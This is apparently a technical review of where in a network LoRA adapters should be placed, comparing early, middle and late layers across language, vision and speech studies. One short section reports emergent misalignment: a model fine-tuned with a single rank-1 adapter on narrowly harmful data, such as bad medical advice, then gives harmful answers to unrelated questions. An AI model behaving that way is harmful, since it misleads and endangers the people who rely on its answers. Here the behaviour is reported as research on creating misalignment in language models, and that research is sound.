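Suppose a task requires a model to raise the correct answer's score by 6 points, and the adapters in the early, middle and late thirds of the network can each add any amount. If all three groups train at the same rate, each adds 2 points. If only the late adapters train, they add all 6, and the model performs equally well. The task therefore doesn't need early adapters. But when all three groups are trained, the early ones still provide a third of the increase, and removing them would lower the score by 2 points.

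The same result is also compatible with early adapters being sufficient by themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B lost almost no performance when only its first 20 layers had adapters.

Training adapters only in later layers guarantees that the earlier layers' features are preserved. If the first adapter is in layer 20, layers 1 to 19 compute exactly what they compute in the base model for any input. Anyone who relies on a probe at layer 10 can keep it working this way, and a comparison with LoRA in every layer shows how much the restriction reduces performance.

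### Unequal capacity and surgical fine-tuning

Several methods give some layers more capacity than others. AdaLoRA (2023) represents each update in an SVD-like form and, as Ogawa and colleagues describe it, moves its parameter budget between matrices according to importance scores. In its original experiments, much of the budget went to the MLPs and upper layers. MoLA, from *Higher Layers Need More LoRA Experts* (2024), puts several adapters in each layer and selects among them for each token. It worked better when the upper layers had more adapters than the lower ones. LISA (2024) started from the observation that LoRA's weight norms were very uneven, with the largest at the bottom or top of the network. It trains the embedding and output head throughout and samples a few of the layers between them at random.

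A study of image recognition had already given reason to doubt that upper layers should always get more. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block of a network on a small set of new images and froze the rest. (They trained the block's own weights and did not use LoRA.) The best block depended on how the new data differed from the old:

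- For corrupted images, such as blurred ones, the first block was best.
- For familiar classes with new members, such as different kinds of vegetable, a middle block was best.
- For changed labels, the last layer was best.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training only the best block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for full fine-tuning. With reversed labels, the figures were 93.8% and 85.9%.

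They found a similar contrast in a vision transformer. On tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting varied, training only the embedding layer gave 95.6%, while training the last three layers gave 87.5%. On satellite images from different regions, training the last three layers gave the best result, 44.9%, while training only the embedding layer gave 36.0%.

A two-layer network shows why. It computes v·φ(Wx), where φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a matrix C corrupts every input, so that x becomes Cx, and C is invertible, then a new first layer WC⁻¹ undoes the damage exactly:

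φ(WC⁻¹Cx) = φ(Wx).

Changing v alone may not be enough, because the frozen first layer may have discarded information needed for the correct output. If instead the correct outputs all change sign, replacing v with −v solves the problem. Changing W alone can fail in this case, because the network can't produce a negative output if every entry of v is positive.

This argument doesn't automatically carry over to LoRA. The required change to the first layer is W(C⁻¹ − I), which has low rank if the corruption affects only a few directions. But if the corruption doubles every input, the required change is −W/2, which has the same rank as W, so even a simple corruption can need more than a low-rank adapter in the first layer.

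Lee and colleagues also damaged a network by adding noise to the weights of one block, then trained a single block to repair it. Training the damaged block restored accuracy to about 92% in every case. When the damage was in the first block, training the third block reached only 48.0% accuracy, and training the last layer reached only 33.7%. But when the damage was in the last layer, training the third block compensated almost perfectly, reaching 92.0%.

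The advantage of training one block was largest when there was little new data. With corrupted images, the gap between training only the first block and training everything shrank as the number of examples grew.

### Choosing half the layers by CKA

Ogawa and colleagues put LoRA adapters only in the half of the layers with the lowest CKA between input and output, because they assume that the layers that change their input most are the most useful to adapt. They measure CKA on the new task's data before fine-tuning the model. In encoders, they leave out the first layer, though adding it back changed the results of the 12-layer RoBERTa-base by less than 0.2 points on average.

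The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. All the adapters have rank 128, so adapting half the layers halves the number of trainable parameters.

| Model and test | All layers | Half chosen by CKA | Middle half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2-7B, GSM8K | 42.85 | 47.28 | 45.33 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, HumanEval | 18.35 | 21.77 | 23.80 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 69.50 | 72.76 | 71.95 |
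| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 43.78 | 48.20 | 40.63 |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 75.11 | 74.58 | 76.72 |
| Gemma-7B, HumanEval | 53.70 | 51.56 | 50.20 |

Training half the layers seems to work better than training all of them in the first two models, but Ogawa and colleagues took the all-layer scores from another paper. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the two groups trained or tested their models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, Ogawa's group ran both versions itself and got 79.26% with half the layers and 79.49% with all of them. These results are good evidence that training half the layers can be enough, but not that leaving layers out improves a model.

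Choosing layers by CKA also had no clear advantage in scores over taking the middle half. It won 13 of 24 comparisons across three models, four tests and two kinds of low-rank adapter.

The most useful result on early versus late layers comes from a test on RoBERTa-base with fixed choices of six layers. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the CKA choice beat the middle six layers by 0.2 points, the last six by 1.3 and the first six by 2.5. The last six layers therefore beat the first six by only 1.2 points, and the middle six beat both.

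Adapting only a few layers achieved most of the performance. RoBERTa-base averaged 78.7 with one adapted layer, 83.7 with three, and 85.0 with nine. Adapting only late layers can also speed up training, because backpropagation can stop at the lowest adapter. In these tests, selections without early layers trained up to 1.4 times as fast as full LoRA, while selections with early layers trained only about 1.1 times as fast.

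### Tasks that a few late layers can learn

*Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports that training LoRA adapters in only the last five layers of LLaMA-3.2-3B gave results close to those of full LoRA, which has adapters in every layer. The paper studies hyperfitting, where training a language model on a small dataset until it has almost memorised the data makes its writing less repetitive. The training loss fell to about 0.043 in both cases. The share of distinct words in the output was 0.600 with adapters in the last five layers and 0.634 with full LoRA.

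*Beyond Temperature* concludes that the gradients for hyperfitting are concentrated in the final layers. The match in loss doesn't show this, because two sets of layers can reach the same loss even if the gradients are equally large in both. A few early layers might also be able to memorise a small dataset. Training only five early layers would test whether the late layers are special.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains a model to give confidence scores that match how often it is right, and compares adapters at different depths. The main measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On Llama 3.2-3B, the error was 0.039 with adapters in either four late layers or four middle layers, and 0.046 with adapters in four early layers. Adapting all 28 layers gave the worst error, 0.058.

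The method uses late layers by default, but the results for that choice are mixed. The early adapters were better than the late ones at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.619 against 0.592, where guessing gives 0.5), and the model also answered slightly more questions correctly with the early adapters. The number of layers mattered more than their position in this study. Using four layers instead of eight roughly doubled the calibration error in two other models.

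### Safety training and rank-one updates

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* found that LoRA could largely avoid this. LoRA made models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their maths, science and programming scores stayed close to the originals.

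A rank of 1 was sufficient, but when full fine-tuning made the same model refuse harmful requests, the update in most layers had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it roughly counts the directions in which the update is large. Full fine-tuning used many more directions than the task required. Training can likewise change early layers when they are trainable, even if the task doesn't require it.

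The study's theory explains when a low rank helps. It considers a linear model that learns a new task after an old one, with the two tasks using input directions at right angles to each other. Let C be the loss from always answering zero, r the adapter's rank, and D_new and D_old the stable ranks of the two tasks. The loss on the new task is then at least

C(1 − r/D_new),

so an adapter of rank 8 can't do well on a task with a stable rank of 20, where its loss is at least 60% of C. A rank that is higher than necessary damages the old task instead. If the new task needs only rank r₀, then under the study's further assumptions the old task's loss is at most about

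C(r − r₀)/D_old.

With r = 8 and r₀ = 1, this is 6% of C if the old task has a stable rank of 118.5, but 45% if it has a stable rank of 15.5. If reasoning uses many directions, as the study assumes, a spare rank or two should do it little harm. When the researchers gave the same safety training to a small instruction-following model, LoRA no longer preserved the model's other abilities well. They suggest that following simple instructions uses fewer directions, but they did not measure this.

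The theory covers only a single matrix, but one experiment compared adapters at different depths. The researchers trained rank-1 adapters in layers 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40 of a 48-layer model. Adapters in layers 17–32 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. They did as well as adapters in all layers on maths and science, and slightly worse on programming.

Both the early and late groups gave a clearly worse balance, which is evidence against a special role for late layers. However, the groups overlap, with the middle and late ones sharing eight of their sixteen layers. No group includes the first few or last several layers, so the experiment can't show what adapters at either end of the network would do.

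### One adapter in one layer

Even a single adapter can change a model's behaviour broadly. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with one rank-1 adapter.

A rank-1 adapter writes along a single direction, and only the amount depends on the input. The layers below it are unchanged, so broad changes in behaviour don't require changes throughout the network. But even if an adapter succeeds at one depth, adapters at other depths might too.

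*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* tested a single rank-8 adapter at many depths. The adapter acts directly on the residual stream at the input of one layer. The main task is to follow a chain of assignments, such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B", and identify what the last variable refers to. Training the adapter at layer 14 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

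The adapter was much less effective when placed too late in the model. With the adapter at layer 20, the model could reliably follow 20.5 lines, but with it at layer 21, the model could follow only 5.2. Two other models had similar limits between layers 12 and 15.

The frozen layers explain this sudden drop. In the base model, information about which chain a line belongs to passes along only the first few lines. The early adapter lets attention heads in the middle layers pass it much further, each layer building on the one before. The adapter can't move information between tokens itself, so it must come before those layers. Blocking attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line it refers to reduced accuracy to chance, while blocking the same connections in layers 23 to 29 made almost no difference.

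The result also held on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers trained ordinary LoRA adapters in the early, late or all layers of three models. The table shows how many percentage points each gained over the frozen model.

| Model | Early layers | All layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 12.8 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 10.6 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
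| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 20.9 | 10.7 |

In Qwen and OLMo, the early adapters alone provided at least 86% of the full gain, while the late ones provided less than a tenth. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that early adapters are unimportant. Training a model's first layers also beat training its last ones in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, but the difference was smaller.

Where the limit lies depends on the model. The researchers tried to predict it from the frozen model by finding the layer where a variable's own token stops affecting the answer. The prediction was close enough to meet their preset standard in three of four new models. Across all nine models, it missed by an average of 2.22 layers, compared with 2.27 for always choosing the layer at 48% of the network's depth. The 48% rule was fitted afterwards to the same nine models, so it may do worse on others.

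### Unusual speech and new languages

If the pattern for corrupted images is general, early adapters should also work well for speech that sounds unlike the training data. Muller and Roberts (2026) tested this in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*. Dysarthric speech is hard to understand because the speaker has difficulty controlling the muscles used for speaking. They adapted the audio encoders of two speech recognition models, the 24-layer Qwen3-ASR and the 12-layer Whisper-small, to Mandarin sentences and English words.

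The table shows the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct text. Each result for an adapted model is an average over three training runs, tested on speakers who were not in the training data.

| Adapted encoder layers | Qwen3-ASR, Mandarin | Qwen3-ASR, English | Whisper-small, Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.06 | 41.95 | 77.57 |
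| Early third | 35.52 | 51.85 | 56.28 |
| Middle third | 30.71 | 36.62 | 55.16 |
| Late third | 29.88 | 34.41 | 56.95 |
| All | 31.19 | 32.75 | 53.56 |

In Qwen3-ASR, early adapters were the worst choice in both languages. In English they were clearly worse than no adaptation, raising the error rate by 9.9 points. In Whisper-small, early adapters lowered the error rate by 21.3 points and did about as well as late adapters. Adapting all layers was again best for Whisper-small on English.

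So unusual input doesn't always need early adapters. Whisper-small made so many errors before adaptation that an early adapter had less to damage, which may explain part of the difference between the models. The test sets were also small, with six Mandarin speakers and five English ones. In Mandarin, none of Qwen3-ASR's differences from the unadapted model were statistically clear, and early adapters improved recognition for four of the six speakers but made it much worse for the other two.

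Sometimes the unadapted model transcribed a recording correctly, while the model with early adapters wrote fluent text unrelated to the audio. Muller and Roberts suspect that this happens because the frozen language model at the end of the system falls back on typical phrases when the encoder's output becomes unfamiliar. They did not test this directly, but it is plausible because a change in an early layer passes through all the frozen layers above it.

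They also tested whether a probe could identify the best layers to adapt. An earlier study of Whisper had recommended the middle layers because phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) seemed to become readable there. When Muller and Roberts trained their own probes, phonemes were most readable between 83% and 92% of the way through the encoder, for both models and both languages. The best layers to adapt still varied, so a layer from which a probe can read phonemes isn't necessarily one where an adapter helps.

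Research on adapting models to new languages gives some support for training adapters in both the early and late layers. In *Adapting Where It Matters*, Xiao, Holden and Dang (2026) trained probes on each decoder layer of Whisper large-v2 to identify the language being spoken. Accuracy was close to 100% in the early and late layers but fell to about 93% near layer 17. They inferred that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, so adapters there should be small.

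The DAMA method lowers the adapter's rank from 32 at layer 1 to 8 by about a third of the way through the decoder, then raises it towards the last layer. It also freezes the LoRA matrix A in the middle layers. Across 18 languages, the average word error rate was 39.73% with DAMA and 39.71% with standard LoRA, which had more than four times as many trainable parameters.

The evidence for the theory behind DAMA is weaker than this efficiency suggests. Giving every layer the same rank only slightly raised the error rate on ten of the languages, from 43.20% to 43.67%. Allowing A to train in the middle layers lowered the rate from 43.20% to 42.98%, so protecting those layers by freezing A slightly hurt performance on the new languages. Xiao and colleagues also didn't train the early or late layers alone, which would have shown whether both are necessary.

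In these experiments, letting training data decide where capacity goes worked poorly when data was scarce. With only half an hour of speech per language, AdaLoRA had an error rate of 90.2%, compared with 64.8% for standard LoRA and 64.1% for DAMA. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's importance scores are unreliable with so little data.

Some designers now put adapters only in early layers when a model must accept a new kind of input. *AuRA* (2026) adapts the first layers of a language model to process audio directly and freezes the rest to keep the model's reasoning abilities. The early layers learn the new task and the late layers supply general abilities, which reverses the usual division. *AuRA* does not test this design against late adapters.

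### Rank, learning rate and choice of matrices

Adapting only some layers usually also reduces the number of trainable parameters. In the dysarthric speech experiments, adapters in all layers had three times as many parameters as adapters in one third. Muller and Roberts tested whether this mattered by tripling the rank in Qwen3-ASR on the Mandarin recordings, and found no clear benefit. Ogawa and colleagues doubled the rank in their chosen layers of RoBERTa-base to match the parameter count of full LoRA, but the average score rose only from 84.70 to 84.79. In the MuSiQue experiments, early layers also had the advantage when the groups of layers were equal in size. A shortage of parameters therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the differences between depths.

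Learning rate could matter more. An early adapter's change passes through more frozen layers, which may amplify it, so a rate that suits late adapters could be too high for early ones. This might explain why early adapters made Qwen3-ASR worse, since Muller and Roberts used the same training recipe at every depth. An adapter whose B stays at zero leaves the base model unchanged, so early adapters could have matched the unadapted model. The poor result therefore shows only how they perform when trained with those settings. Tuning the learning rate separately at each depth would show whether they could do better.

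Lee and colleagues offer one way to set the rates automatically. They give each weight matrix a learning rate in proportion to

‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖.

This method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven of the paper's main datasets. It would need a change for LoRA, because B starts at zero, so computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the norm of the frozen matrix instead would avoid the problem.

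The choice of matrices can matter as much as the choice of layers. In the safety study, adapters on the MLP's up-projection, which expands the vector entering the MLP, worked at least as well as adapters on the whole MLP. Adapters on the down-projection, which writes the result back to the residual stream, did noticeably worse. The study compared depths using only up-projection adapters, so the middle layers might not be best for other matrices.

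On the assignment chains, both types of adapter worked better at layer 14 than at layer 26. In this comparison, an adapter on the residual stream at layer 14 scored 96.5% on 24-line chains, and ordinary LoRA on all seven of that layer's weight matrices scored 90.0%. At layer 26 they scored 54.5% and 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

Random variation between training runs can also make adapters at one depth look better than those at another. After one run per setting, Muller and Roberts reported that late adapters beat middle ones on Mandarin by 1.52 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. After three runs the difference was 0.83 points, and the interval ran from 2.06 points in favour of the late adapters to 1.86 in favour of the middle ones.
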